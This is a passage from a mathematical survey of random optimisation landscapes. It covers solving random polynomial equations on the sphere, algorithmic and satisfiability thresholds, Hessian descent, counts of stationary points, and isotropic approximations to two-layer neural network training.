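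For ξ(t) = 1 + t, the bound reaches zero at α = ½, as the linear algebra says it should. Expanding the square in general gives

ξ(1)/2 − √(ξ(1)ξ′(1)/α) + ξ′(1)/(2α).

The first two terms are the central limit approximation, with √(2ξ(1)ξ′(1)) as the depth. The last term is what keeps the energy from going below zero:

| n/d | Gaussian approximation | Lowest energy u |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.859 | 0.864 |
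| 10 | 0.553 | 0.603 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −0.41 | 0.086 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0 |

Montanari and Subag show that the bound is exact for large d if ξ(1)ξ′(1) ≥ ξ′(1)² + ξ(1)ξ″(1). Linear equations satisfy this inequality, which is the old condition for a single group (the first derivative at overlap 1 is at least the second) applied to ξ² instead of ξ.

When the equations are linear, the loss has few stationary points. Fyodorov and Tublin (2021), in *Optimization landscape in the simplest constrained random least-square problem*, counted them for n > d, with noise g of variance σ². A stationary point on the sphere satisfies (AᵀA − λ)x = −Aᵀg, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier. Solving for x gives its squared length as a function of λ, which must equal the squared radius of the sphere. This function diverges at each of the d eigenvalues of AᵀA and has a single minimum between neighbouring ones,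 so each gap between eigenvalues contains two solutions or none. One more solution lies below all the eigenvalues and one above them.

The number of stationary points is between 2 and 2d. Without noise there are 2d, the eigenvectors and their opposites, and with strong noise only the minimum and the maximum remain. The eigenvalues are of order d and neighbouring ones differ by order 1, so noise with a variance of order 1/d removes a sizeable share of the points. The energy rises with λ, so the smallest λ corresponds to the global minimum. Fyodorov and Tublin used this fact to calculate the minimum loss, then derived the result again with the replica trick.

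### When nonlinear equations have solutions

The sphere has dimension d − 1, and each equation removes one dimension. If n nonlinear equations have common solutions, these almost always form a smooth manifold of dimension d − n − 1. The global minima of a loss with a million parameters and 160,000 data points would then form a set of dimension 839,999, whereas the minima of the p-spin model are isolated.

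Subag proved that if the equations have no constant or linear terms, solutions exist with high probability for n up to d − 1. At n = d − 1 the solutions are isolated points, and their number is close to (ξ′(1)/ξ(1))^(n/2). For 100 cubic equations in 101 variables, that is 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³.

With a constant term, solutions can disappear well before n reaches d. The ratio n/d at which they disappear is the satisfiability threshold, which Montanari and Subag bound from both sides. The comparison argument gives the upper bound ξ′(1)/ξ(1). A second upper bound uses the depth D of a single Gaussian landscape. Write F_i(x) = √ξ₀·g_i + G_i(x), with ξ₀ = ξ(0), and project the n errors onto the direction of g. The constant part contributes √(ξ₀n). The rest is a Gaussian landscape with covariance ξ − ξ₀, whose lowest value is −√d·D. The length of the error vector is therefore at least √(ξ₀n) −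 √d·D, so there are no solutions if n/d exceeds D²/ξ₀.

For ξ(t) = 1 + 0.0625t³, the depth is 0.25 × 1.657, so the limit is 0.172. For ξ(t) = 1 + 0.1089t¹⁰, where 0.1089 is 0.33², the depth is 0.33 × 2.135 and the limit is 0.50. Above these ratios, not even near-solutions exist. Montanari and Subag prove that solutions exist at low enough ratios by comparing the average squared number of solutions with the square of the average number, as Subag did for minima. In the degree-10 example, this proves existence up to a ratio of about 0.317.

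The replica method gives sharper values. In *A continuous constraint satisfaction problem for the rigidity transition in confluent tissues*, Urbani (2022) studied equations h_i(x) = p₀ with random functions h_i and a common target p₀. The equations are a simplified model of a sheet of living cells, each with a target shape. The tissue flows if every cell can attain its target shape and is rigid otherwise. Urbani showed that a common target gives the same phase diagram as independent Gaussian targets of variance p₀², so p₀² corresponds to ξ(0).

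For quadratic h_i, Urbani found that replica symmetry breaks before solutions disappear. As the target grows, the solutions first form one group, then a continuous hierarchy like the SK model's, and the minimum energy rises above zero only after that. Using Urbani's formulas, Montanari and Subag calculated thresholds of about 0.16 for the cubic example and 0.41 for the degree-10 one, but these values have not been proved.

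### The Hessian has two parts

To find out whether an algorithm reaches the solutions, we need the curvature of H. Differentiating the sum of squares twice gives

∇²H = Σ ∇F_i ∇F_iᵀ + Σ F_i ∇²F_i.

At a fixed point x of squared length t, the value F_i and its gradient and second derivatives in directions orthogonal to x are independent. Their variances are ξ(t), ξ′(t) and ξ″(t), where the last applies to the off-diagonal second derivatives.

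The first sum is therefore ξ′(t)·ZᵀZ, where Z is an n × (d − 1) matrix of independent standard Gaussians. A random matrix of the form ZᵀZ is called a Wishart matrix. It has no negative eigenvalues, and if n < d − 1, a fraction of about 1 − α of its eigenvalues is exactly zero. The second sum is a symmetric Gaussian matrix, as in a Gaussian landscape, but the variance of its entries, ξ″(t)·ΣF_i² = 2ξ″(t)H, now depends on the energy H.

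At high energy, the symmetric matrix is large and gives the Hessian many downhill directions. As H falls to zero, the symmetric matrix vanishes and leaves the Wishart matrix, whose d − 1 − n flat directions run along the manifold of solutions. In a Gaussian landscape, by contrast, the Hessian's eigenvalues have the same spread at every energy and only shift together.

For large d, the lowest eigenvalue of the whole matrix is −z·d, where

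z = min over m > 0 of [1/m + a²m − αb/(1 + bm)], a² = 2αu·ξ″(t), b = ξ′(t).

Without the Wishart part, z would be 2a, the edge of the semicircle. The Wishart part cannot lower any eigenvalue, so z is at most 2a. On the flat directions of the Wishart part, which span (1 − α)d dimensions, only the symmetric matrix contributes, so z is at least 2a√(1 − α). In the degree-10 example with α = 0.2, a point on the unit sphere with u = 0.1 has a = 0.626 and z ≈ 1.17, between the bounds of 1.12 and 1.25.

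### From the lowest eigenvalue to the energy reached

Montanari and Subag run Hessian descent from the centre of the sphere, as in a Gaussian landscape. At the centre, only the constants remain and u = ξ(0)/2. Each step of squared length δ lowers H by at least about ½δ·z·d. Dividing by n gives an equation for the energy at squared length t:

du/dt = −z/(2α).

The energy u also enters z through a, so the descent slows as u approaches zero. As in a Gaussian landscape, the eigenvalue bound holds at every point of the ball at once, so the equation is valid along the actual path.

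We can solve the equation by hand if we replace z by each of its two limits. Let A = (∫₀¹ √ξ″(t) dt)²/ξ(0). The algorithmic threshold, below which the descent brings the energy as close to zero as we like, lies between A/(1 + A) and A. In the cubic example, the integral is 0.25 × 1.633, so A = 0.167 and the threshold is between 0.143 and 0.167. In the degree-10 example, A = 0.392 and the threshold is between 0.282 and 0.392. Montanari and Subag solved the full equation numerically and found thresholds of about 0.16 and 0.35 for the two examples.

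If ξ has a linear term, gradient steps come before Hessian descent. They lead to an approximate stationary point on a smaller sphere, whose squared radius q minimises ξ(q)ξ′(q)/q, and Hessian descent continues from there in the directions orthogonal to that point. Setting the derivative of this ratio to zero gives Huang and Sellke's condition for Gaussian landscapes, again with ξ² in place of ξ. For equations with ξ(1)ξ′(1) ≥ ξ′(1)² + ξ(1)ξ″(1), including linear ones, the gradient steps alone reach the global minimum.

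Without a constant term, the two thresholds coincide at n/d = 1. In *On Smale's 17th problem over the reals*, Montanari and Subag (2024) studied random polynomials with no terms of lower degree. They sought a point from which Newton's method converges quadratically to an exact solution, which is a stronger requirement than small energy. If no degree exceeds d², a version of Hessian descent finds such a point in polynomial time for n up to d minus a constant times √(d·log d). The square root is about 300 for d = 10,000. The descent needs n to be somewhat below d because its downhill curvature comes from the d − 1 − n flat directions of the Wishart matrix.

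Montanari and Subag also tested the theory on non-Gaussian equations. Each F_i was an average of many functions of the form φ(⟨x, a⟩) with random vectors a, and they chose φ so that the covariance matched a given ξ. Hessian descent followed the predicted energy curve, and the Hessian's eigenvalues followed the predicted distribution throughout. Stochastic gradient descent ended close to the energy predicted for Hessian descent. No theorem covers it in this setting, and why it comes so close to the optimum is an open problem.

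### Solutions that Lipschitz algorithms cannot approach

In November 2026, Montanari and Subag proved a matching lower bound in *Tight Lipschitz Hardness for Solving Random Polynomial Equations*. For any Lipschitz algorithm and any fixed ε > 0, the output's energy per equation is at least the descent's minus ε, except with probability exponentially small in n.

The proof follows the tree argument for Gaussian landscapes, but it bounds the energy one level at a time:

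1. Let p(t) be the correlation that two systems of equations need for the algorithm's outputs on them to have average overlap t. Add up independent random systems along the paths of the tree, with weights chosen so that the systems at two vertices whose paths separate at overlap t have correlation p(t). At the root, the system is identically zero.
2. Assign to each inner vertex the rescaled average of the algorithm's outputs at the ends of the branches beyond it. The children of a vertex then lie in nearly orthogonal directions from it.
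3. Moving outwards by one level adds fresh randomness, which raises the energy, while a good choice of children lowers it. For many children, the average energy is at least the parent's energy plus an explicit amount.
4. Adding up the levels gives a differential equation for a lower bound that depends on p. Its smallest value over all possible p equals the energy that Hessian descent reaches.

For the degree-10 example, this does not prove that there are solutions algorithms cannot find. Algorithms stop at 0.35, and the threshold of 0.41 is a replica prediction. The analysis of the algorithm proves existence only up to 0.35, and only for near-solutions.

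At higher degree, exact solutions can exist that Lipschitz algorithms fail to find. For ξ(t) = 10 + t¹⁰⁰, these algorithms fail when n/d is above A = 0.396, but the bound from the average square shows that exact solutions exist up to a ratio of about 0.546. With d = 1,000,000 and n = 500,000, the solutions form a manifold of 499,999 dimensions, yet every Lipschitz algorithm stops at an energy per equation of at least 0.06, about 1% of the energy at a random point. If ξ(0) = γ·log p for a fixed γ > 1, then as the degree p grows, the satisfiability threshold tends to 1/γ while the algorithmic threshold falls towards zero like 4/(γ·log p).

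### When repeated runs return different solutions

Below the algorithmic threshold, the solution that stochastic gradient descent finds can start to depend on the order of the data as n/d grows. Montanari and Subag ran the algorithm twice from the same random point, with the data in a different order each time. They used d = 200 and the covariance function 1 + 0.5625t³, whose algorithmic threshold is 0.845. For n/d below about 0.3, both runs ended at almost the same solution. Above that, the distance between the two solutions grew quickly. Near the threshold, it was comparable to their distance from the starting point, which was close to 90 degrees.

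For a variant of their own algorithm, they calculated a sharp sensitivity threshold of 0.3506. The variant looks for a solution as close as possible to the starting point x₀. It searches the points that have a given overlap q with x₀, beginning near q = 1 and lowering q until a solution appears. On each such slice, the equations are again isotropic and Gaussian, with covariance function

ξ(q² + (1 − q²)t).

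This has a linear term, so the search starts with the gradient phase, which gives the same result in every run. Runs differ only if the search also needs Hessian steps, whose directions the variant picks at random.

We can work out when that happens. The gradient phase is enough on its own as long as the exactness condition holds on the slice. It then finds solutions on the slice if α ≤ (1 − q²)·ξ′(1)/ξ(1). Combining the two conditions gives

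α_sens = ξ′²/(ξ′² + ξ·ξ″), with all terms taken at overlap 1.

For ξ(t) = 1 + 0.5625t³, the threshold is 2.848/(2.848 + 5.273) ≈ 0.351. Below the threshold, the nearest solution has overlap √(1 − αξ(1)/ξ′(1)) with the starting point. At α = 0.25 the overlap is 0.877, which corresponds to an angle of 29 degrees.

For stochastic gradient descent, the change was gradual and depended on the step size, so the formula is only a guide there. Such a change still limits two common tools. Neural tangent theory, which replaces each F_i by its linear approximation around the starting point, predicts that small disturbances never matter. Influence functions use a small perturbation to estimate how one data point affects a trained model, and they become unreliable when reshuffling the data alone leads to a distant solution.

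The thresholds for the two main examples are:

| Ratio n/d at which | 1 + 0.0625t³ | 1 + 0.1089t¹⁰ | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs begin to differ | 0.08 | 0.10 | Proved for the two-phase variant |
| Lipschitz algorithms stop finding near-solutions | 0.16 | 0.35 | Proved |
| Solutions disappear | 0.16 | 0.41 | Replica method |
| Near-solutions are certainly absent | 0.172 | 0.50 | Proved |

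In the cubic example, any gap between the algorithmic and satisfiability thresholds is too small to show at two digits.

### Counting stationary points above the floor

The Kac–Rice formula also applies to sums of squares, but the Hessian now depends on the energy, which makes the count harder. Kent-Dobias's method for keeping the absolute value of the determinant handles this. For large n/d, the complexity of all stationary points together is

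½·log(ξ′(1)/ξ(1) + ξ″(1)/ξ′(1)),

if this is positive, and zero otherwise. It is what the formula for a Gaussian landscape gives if we insert ξ². Surprisingly, the result holds exactly well below the range where the central limit theorem applies. For ξ(q) = q² + q³, it is 0.706 for every n/d above 0.61, which for d = 100 means about 4 × 10³⁰ stationary points.

When n/d is below 0.61, the most numerous stationary points lie at zero energy, at the edge of the solution set, and the complexity depends on n/d. In general, this change occurs at n/d = ξ′²/(ξ′² + ξξ″), which is also the expression for the sensitivity threshold. It is unclear whether there is a reason for the match, since one calculation counts stationary points over the whole sphere and the other follows an algorithm from a single starting point.

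Selecting marginal minima takes a special technique in these landscapes, whereas in a Gaussian landscape it is enough to fix the shift of the Hessian. Kent-Dobias (2024), in *Conditioning the complexity of random landscapes on marginal optima*, writes the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian as the ground-state energy of an auxiliary quadratic problem and requires that energy to be zero. The calculation then adjusts the average curvature until the whole edge of the spectrum, not just one stray eigenvalue, lies at zero.

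Kent-Dobias applied this to maximising the sum of squares rather than minimising it, because the low minima of least-squares problems form either one group, which is trivial, or a continuous hierarchy, which is very hard to calculate. With a single function F₁, maximising F₁² means finding the highest or lowest points of a spherical spin glass, where algorithms get stuck among separate groups. Minimising it leads to the set where F₁ = 0, which is flat and well connected. The later method that keeps the absolute value of the determinant also works for the least-squares loss itself. Kent-Dobias used it to calculate the average number of marginal minima and maxima at each energy for ξ(q) = q² + q³ and n/d = 1.5.

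### The shape of the solution set

Every point on a manifold of exact solutions is stationary, so counting stationary points of H gives no information about the manifold's structure. In *On the topology of solutions to random continuous constraint satisfaction problems*, Kent-Dobias instead calculates the average Euler characteristic of the solution set, for equations V_i(x) = V₀ with a common target V₀. The calculation uses the height along a random direction, restricted to the solution set, and counts its stationary points with alternating signs.

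The highest and lowest points of the set make two contributions, which add up to 2 or 0, as for a sphere. These points have overlaps ±√(1 − αξ(1)/ξ′(1)) with the chosen direction, where ξ includes V₀² as its constant term. For the linear equations ξ(t) = 1 + t, the positive overlap is √(1 − 2α). Linear algebra gives the same value, because the solutions form a sphere of squared radius (1 − 2α)/(1 − α) inside a space that contains a share 1 − α of the squared length of a random direction. This is also the overlap of the nearest solution in the sensitivity analysis.

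For linear equations, there is nothing else. For nonlinear ones, the middle latitudes can add an exponentially large term. With covariance ½q³ for the V_i and n/d = ½, the picture changes with the target as follows:

| Target V₀ | Euler characteristic | Suggested shape |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.099 | Large and negative, plus a sphere-like part | Many holes |
| 1.099 to 1.394 | Large and negative, without a sphere-like part | Many holes |
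| 1.394 to 1.440 | Large and positive | Many separate pieces |
| Above 1.440 | Essentially zero | No solutions |

The last threshold agrees with the replica method where the two have been compared. For quadratic equations with covariance ½q² and n/d = ¼, the threshold is 1.867, while Urbani's replica calculation gives 1.871. Urbani attributes the difference to numerical error.

For the degree-10 example with V₀ = 1, the same formulas predict that the "many separate pieces" range starts at n/d ≈ 0.325 and that solutions disappear at 0.414. Hessian descent finds near-solutions up to 0.35, so it still works in part of the range where the solution set seems to have broken up. Exponentially many small pieces can give a large positive Euler characteristic even if one extended piece remains. The calculation also averages over all draws of the equations, and for some parameters Kent-Dobias found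 signs that this average does not represent a typical draw.

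## When the covariance is not isotropic

The calculations so far assume that the covariance depends only on the overlap of two points, but the covariance of a neural network's errors depends on more than the overlap. A landscape that can be solved with linear algebra shows how much this matters.

### A quadratic form that uses a quarter of its coordinates

The isotropic quadratic form F(x) = Σ G_ij x_i x_j has variance 1 at every point of the unit sphere, and its depth is √2 ≈ 1.414. If i and j instead run over only the first quarter of the coordinates and the sum is multiplied by 4, the covariance at x and y is 16⟨x_S, y_S⟩², where x_S is the part of x in that quarter. At a typical point, |x_S|² is close to ¼, so the variance is again close to 1.

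The lowest eigenvalue of a symmetric Gaussian matrix grows in magnitude like the square root of the matrix's size, so a matrix with a quarter of the rows has a lowest eigenvalue half as large. Multiplying that eigenvalue by 4 makes the minimum twice as deep as in the isotropic case, at −2.828 per parameter. The lowest point is nonzero only in the first quarter of the coordinates. If |x_S|² = w, the energy per parameter is at least −2.828w, so a point within 1% of the minimum has at least 99% of its squared length in that quarter.

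No isotropic landscape of degree 2 fits this one well. Matching the average variance predicts half the true depth, and matching the largest variance, 16, predicts twice the true depth. The overlap also constrains the covariance only weakly. Two points with overlap 0.5 have covariance 4 if the whole overlap comes from the first quarter and 0 if it comes from the rest.

The Hessian of H/d at the minimum also differs. In the isotropic form, its eigenvalues fill the interval from 0 to 5.66. Here a quarter of them fill the interval from 0 to 11.3, and the other three quarters all equal 5.66.

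The depth also depends on how we constrain x. If we fix |x_S|² at ¼ instead of letting squared length move between coordinates, the depth falls from 2.828 to 0.707. For a network, this corresponds to fixing the size of each group of weights separately instead of limiting only their total size. The majorizing measure theorem covers all these cases, but its constants are too loose to distinguish them.

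### The covariance of a two-layer network

Montanari and Subag consider a network with D inputs, m hidden neurons and d = mD weights:

f(z; W) = (a/√m) Σ s_j σ(⟨w_j, z⟩).

Here w_j is the weight vector of neuron j, σ is the activation function, and a is a fixed output scale. The signs s_j are also fixed, half of them +1 and half −1. The inputs z are standard Gaussian vectors, and the labels y are random and equal to +1 or −1. Averaging over both gives the covariance of the error F = y − f at two settings of the weights:

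E[F(W)F(W′)] = 1 + (a²/m) Σ s_j s_l · E[σ(⟨w_j, z⟩)σ(⟨w′_l, z⟩)].

The sum runs over all pairs of a neuron j in the first network and a neuron l in the second. For unit weight vectors, each average is a function K of the overlap ⟨w_j, w′_l⟩. The covariance therefore depends on m² overlaps, or 400 when m = 20, and on the lengths of the weight vectors if these vary.

Reordering neurons that have the same sign leaves this covariance unchanged, and so does rotating all the weight vectors together in input space. For 20 neurons, 10 of each sign, there are (10!)² ≈ 1.3 × 10¹³ such orderings. With 20 inputs, the rotations form a family with 190 dimensions, compared with 79,800 for an isotropic landscape with 400 weights.

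The total overlap between two networks does not determine the correlation between their outputs. Suppose that K(q) = q³ and that different neurons have orthogonal weight vectors. Turning every neuron by 60 degrees gives a total overlap of 0.5 and an output correlation of 0.125. Replacing half the neurons with new orthogonal ones and leaving the rest unchanged also gives a total overlap of 0.5, but the output correlation is then 0.5.

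The isotropic landscape is a poor model of a network with a linear activation, σ(x) = x. The network computes ⟨u, z⟩, where u = (a/√m) Σ s_j w_j is a vector with D entries. Fitting n random labels means solving n linear equations for u, which is possible only if D ≥ n, however many weights there are. With 20 inputs and a million neurons, the network has 20 million weights and cannot fit 21 random labels. The isotropic landscape with covariance function 1 + t, which matches the network's variance for a = 1, has solutions for up to 10 million random labels.

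Similarly, with the quadratic activation σ(x) = (x² − 1)/√2, the output depends on the weights only through the symmetric D × D matrix M = Σ s_j w_j w_jᵀ. Each label gives one linear equation for the D(D + 1)/2 independent entries of M, so a network with 20 inputs cannot fit more than 210 random labels.

### Matching an isotropic covariance to the network

Montanari and Subag nevertheless looked for the isotropic landscape that comes closest to the network. They made three changes:

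1. They removed the linear part of the activation, σ₁x, where σ₁ is the average of Gσ(G) for a standard Gaussian G. This part has far fewer degrees of freedom in the network than in a Gaussian landscape.
2. They kept only the terms with j = l, because the random signs should make the others cancel. This works for typical fixed weights but not for all weights at once, and a search for the minimum can find the exceptions.
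3. They replaced the remaining m overlaps with their typical value. If two sets of weights are random apart from having total overlap q, nearly every neuron has length 1 and overlap q with its counterpart.

The result is the covariance function

ξ(q) = 1 + a²·[K(q) − σ₁²q],

to which the theory for sums of squares applies.

The experiments use the ELU activation, which is x for positive x and eˣ − 1 for negative x. For this function, σ₁ ≈ 0.762, ξ(0) ≈ 1 + 0.026a², and the integral of √ξ″ from 0 to 1 is about 0.296a. The bounds from the last section give an algorithmic threshold of n/d ≈ 0.08 for a = 1, between 0.24 and 0.32 for a = 2, and above 0.57 for a = 5.

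Two of the approximations introduce errors that we can estimate. First, the theory ignores the linear part, which can fit about 20 labels by itself in a network with 20 inputs. With 20 neurons, that is already a ratio of 0.05. The second error is the term 0.026a², which comes from the ELU's average of 0.16 over Gaussian inputs. In the real network, the averages of positive and negative neurons cancel if the weight vectors have equal lengths, but the second step keeps their squares. At a = 5, this adds 0.64 to a label variance of 1.

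Montanari and Subag trained networks with 20 inputs and 20 neurons on random labels. They started near zero weights, used batches of four examples, and limited the total squared length of the weights to m. They then compared the training error with the energy that the theory predicts for the best Lipschitz algorithm:

| Output scale a | Agreement with the theory | Share of the error's variance at random weights that comes from the nonlinear part |
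|---|---|---|
| 1 | Surprisingly close | 6% |
| 2 | Worse, with the right qualitative behaviour | 21% |
| 5 | Worse, with the right qualitative behaviour | 62% |

The last column follows from the matched covariance. The agreement is close at the scale where the labels account for nearly all of the variance, so any reasonable theory would predict a training error near ½ at that scale for large n/d.

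They also varied the shape of the network while keeping n/d fixed, which should make no difference in an isotropic landscape. A fourfold change in the aspect ratio m/D changed the training error by about 20%. The learning rate and the number of passes through the data had only a mild effect. Montanari and Subag do not expect the matched theory to become exact for large networks. They see it as a starting point, possibly with a more complex covariance.

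### Landscapes with several groups of variables

If we stop the matching after the second step and fix the length of each weight vector, the covariance depends on m overlaps, one for each neuron. In spin-glass theory, this kind of landscape is called a multi-species model. The variables fall into groups, called species, and each species has its own sphere. A share λ_s of the d variables belongs to species s, and the covariance of H is d·ξ(R₁, …, R_r), where R_s is the overlap within species s.

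In the simplest example, the variables form two groups, a unit vector u with d₁ entries and a unit vector v with d₂. The function is F = Σ G_ij u_i v_j, with covariance function ξ = R₁R₂. Its minimum is minus the largest singular value of G. That singular value is close to √d₁ + √d₂, so the depth is √λ₁ + √λ₂. This is 1.414 for equal groups and 1.366 if one group has a quarter of the variables.

This example already defeats one half of the proof of Parisi's formula. Guerra's interpolation bounds the depth because a certain remainder is never negative, and for ξ = R₁R₂ the remainder is

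(R₁ − q₁)(R₂ − q₂),

where q₁ and q₂ are the prescribed overlaps. It is negative whenever one overlap is above its prescribed value and the other is below. The argument works only if ξ is convex as a function of all the overlaps together.

For convex ξ, the formula holds. Panchenko proved it for spins of ±1 with quadratic interactions in *The free energy in a multi-species Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* (2013). His main new step was to show that, for large d, the overlap of the whole system determines the overlap in every group. The order parameter is then a single function, as before, plus one increasing function per group. Bates and Sohn proved the formula on spheres in *Free energy in multi-species mixed p-spin spherical models* (2021). Their companion paper, *Crisanti-Sommers formula and simultaneous symmetry breaking in multi-species spherical spin glasses* (2021), shows that if two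 groups share a quadratic interaction, replica symmetry breaking in one implies breaking with the same number of levels in the other. For non-convex ξ, the depth is known only in special cases such as the example above. Hong-Bin Chen studies such models for spins of ±1 in *Free energy of non-convex multi-species spin glasses with centered Ising spins* (2026).

The algorithmic threshold is easier to find than the depth. Huang and Sellke (2023), in *Algorithmic Threshold for Multi-Species Spherical Spin Glasses*, determined it for every spherical multi-species model, convex or not. They replaced Guerra's interpolation with an estimate that holds at every point of the ball at once, applied to each level of the branching tree in turn. The best algorithm is a version of Hessian descent that can move outwards at a different speed in each group. Let Φ_s(t) be the squared length that group s has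 reached at time t, rising from 0 to 1. If ξ has no linear term,

depth reached = max over Φ of Σ_s √λ_s ∫ √( Φ_s′(t) · d/dt[∂_sξ(Φ(t))] ) dt,

where ∂_sξ is the derivative of ξ with respect to R_s. With one group, this is the integral of √ξ″.

For ξ = R₁R₂, the formula becomes (√λ₁ + √λ₂)·∫√(Φ₁′Φ₂′) dt. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the integral is at most 1. It equals 1 if both groups move at the same speed, so the algorithm reaches the true minimum. In other models, unequal speeds are better. For example, suppose ξ = R₁R₂² and the second group has 10% of the variables. With equal speeds, the algorithm reaches a depth of 1.316. If the small group gets ahead, so that it has covered 41% of its squared length when the large group has covered 25%, the depth is 1.343.

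Huang and Sellke also found that several different schedules can be equally good, which they call algorithmic symmetry breaking. When there is a linear term, a more elaborate algorithm is necessary. It starts from a point correlated with the linear term and reveals the random coefficients gradually, so that it can follow the gradient of each new part.

A real network still doesn't fit this framework exactly, because its covariance also depends on the overlaps between different neurons.

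### Counting minima when only the inputs are isotropic

The Kac–Rice formula doesn't require rotational symmetry, but without it the formula's ingredients are harder to compute. Points on the sphere no longer contribute equally, and the Hessian's eigenvalue density is no longer a shifted semicircle. Gérard Ben Arous, Paul Bourgade and Benjamin McKenna proved for broad classes of such matrices that, to leading order, the logarithm of the average determinant is still the sum of log|λ| over the typical eigenvalue density, so the remaining task is to find that density. For models with several spheres, Kent-Dobias introduces one Lagrange multiplier per sphere, so the Hessian has several shifts instead of one.

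For losses on Gaussian inputs, we can avoid the Gaussian approximation of the landscape entirely. Suppose that the model has a single weight vector w with D entries and that its loss on example i is ℓ(⟨w, z_i⟩), where ℓ may also depend on the label. The Hessian of the average loss is

(1/n) Σ ℓ″(⟨w, z_i⟩) z_i z_iᵀ.

If we fix the n predictions ⟨w, z_i⟩, the parts of the inputs orthogonal to w are still independent Gaussians. The Hessian is therefore a weighted Wishart matrix with weights ℓ″, some of which are negative if the loss is not convex. The distribution of these weights determines the Hessian's eigenvalue density.

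Asgari, Montanari and Saeed (2025), in *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension*, used this structure to bound the average number of local minima for models that depend on a fixed number k of projections of the input, such as two-layer networks with k neurons. The bound is tight if the loss is convex.

Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, worked out the case k = 1 for non-convex losses. They classified the minima by the distributions of the weights and the predictions, and the bound gives an exponential rate for each pair of distributions. If the rate is positive everywhere except at one pair, every local minimum has nearly the same training error and the same distance from the truth. They proved that this happens once n/D exceeds a constant they can calculate, typically if the expected loss has a unique minimiser.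 Earlier general results needed n to grow like D·log D, and log D is about 9 for 10,000 inputs.

They illustrated the result with Tukey regression, which limits the influence of outliers with a loss that stops growing for large errors. For each of 30 data sets with 200 inputs, they ran gradient descent from 30 random starts. Above a certain ratio n/D, all the runs on a data set ended at the same point, and below it they ended far apart. The observed ratio is lower than the theorem's, and Montanari and Saeed give a conjecture for its exact value.

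More data doesn't always remove the extra minima. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, studied a two-layer ReLU network with K neurons that learns to imitate a teacher network with M neurons. They analyzed the expected loss, which corresponds to unlimited data. This loss depends only on the overlaps between neurons, so a few equations describe its stationary points for any input dimension.

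With K = M, Huang and colleagues found families of bad local minima at distinct loss values. In each family, a fixed number of neurons point away from the teacher's neurons, and the others shift to compensate, which holds the misplaced neurons in place. Gradient flow, the continuous-time limit of gradient descent, often ended in one of these families when run from 10,000 random starts. For a teacher with 17 neurons, two extra student neurons were enough to bring most runs close to zero loss. These minima come from the structure of the network and not from random data, so a random landscape with a matching covariance does not predict them.

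One can calculate the training error that an efficient algorithm reaches even where many minima remain. Montanari and Zhou (2026), in *Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization*, did this for models that depend on m projections of Gaussian inputs, with n proportional to D. For a two-layer network with m neurons, they separated the hard part of training, choosing m orthogonal directions in the input space, from the easy part, choosing the output weights and the position of each neuron within those directions. For 20 neurons, the easy part takes 420 numbers, however large D is.

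For the hard part, they used an incremental form of message passing, like the algorithm for the SK model, and proved which training and test errors it reaches. They expect that no polynomial-time algorithm does better, but have not proved a matching lower bound. Their formula for the true minimum is a conjecture derived with the replica method.

In a test with a single direction, the labels came from a ReLU, while the model used a different activation function. Gradient descent on the sphere closely matched the errors the theory predicts for the message passing algorithm. Although training was near-optimal, a method designed for the correct model had a much lower test error.

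### Signals, classes and outlying eigenvalues

Some directions in real data matter more than others, and these can produce single eigenvalues of the Hessian that lie far from the rest. The Hessian at a typical stationary point of an isotropic landscape has no such eigenvalues.

A special direction produces a separate eigenvalue only if it is strong enough. We start with a symmetric Gaussian matrix whose eigenvalues fill the interval from −2 to 2, and subtract θ·vvᵀ, where v is a fixed unit vector. If θ is at most 1, the lowest eigenvalue stays at −2. If θ is larger, one eigenvalue separates from the rest and moves to −(θ + 1/θ). This change is called the BBP transition, after Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché. For θ = 1.5, the separate eigenvalue is −2.17. If we add 2.1 to every eigenvalue, the bulk starts at 0.1 and the outlier is −0.07. At a stationary point with this Hessian,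 the landscape curves upward along every eigenvector but one, and that eigenvector is correlated with v.

Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026), in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, found this effect in phase retrieval, where the task is to recover a hidden unit vector v from the squares of its inner products with n Gaussian vectors. The loss is a relative squared error in those squares, and the weights w also lie on the unit sphere. As in the work on Tukey regression, they counted stationary points with the Kac–Rice formula. Their derivation, which is not fully rigorous, reduced the result to an optimisation over a few numbers.

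The average number of stationary points with few downhill directions stays exponentially large at every finite n/D. At a true minimum, the landscape also cannot curve downwards towards v. Maillard and colleagues added this requirement and obtained a bound on the number of minima that rules them out above a finite n/D. Many minima may remain below that threshold, but as n/D increases, the most numerous ones become unstable towards v well before the threshold is reached.

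To check these predictions, Maillard and colleagues ran gradient descent with 512 variables, first holding the overlap with v at a chosen value and then releasing it. When the starting overlap was zero, gradient descent began to recover v at about the ratio where the most numerous minima become unstable. The agreement was less precise for larger starting overlaps.

Where gradient descent failed, it stopped close to the energy of the most numerous minima, and the Hessian's eigenvalues there matched the predicted density, including its tails. Counting stationary points therefore predicts where the search ends in this case, unlike in some mixed spin glasses. At these failed points, the fitted values were close to the true ones on the training data, even though w had no overlap with the signal v.

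In classification, the outliers are usually large and positive. In 2019, Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli proposed an explanation for the earlier observation that trained classifiers have about as many directions of high curvature as classes. In their model, the network has one output per class, and the gradient of each output with respect to the weights is similar for different inputs. The first part of the Hessian of a squared loss is the sum of g·gᵀ over the gradients g of every output at every input, so the component that an output's gradients share produces one large eigenvalue for that output.

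Suppose there are 10,000 examples, ten outputs and a million weights, each gradient has length 1, and 10% of its squared length is common to all gradients of the same output. The common parts give ten eigenvalues of about 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000. The remaining parts are 100,000 nearly random vectors, which give a largest eigenvalue of about 0.9·(1 + √0.1)² ≈ 1.6. So a fairly weak similarity between gradients is enough to separate the ten directions clearly.

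A search can escape an apparent minimum along the direction of a negative outlier, whereas positive outliers correspond to directions of high curvature, which limit the learning rate. Ten outliers among a million eigenvalues barely change the bulk density, so an isotropic model can reproduce the bulk of a Hessian and still miss the directions that carry the information about classes.

### How the network changes during training

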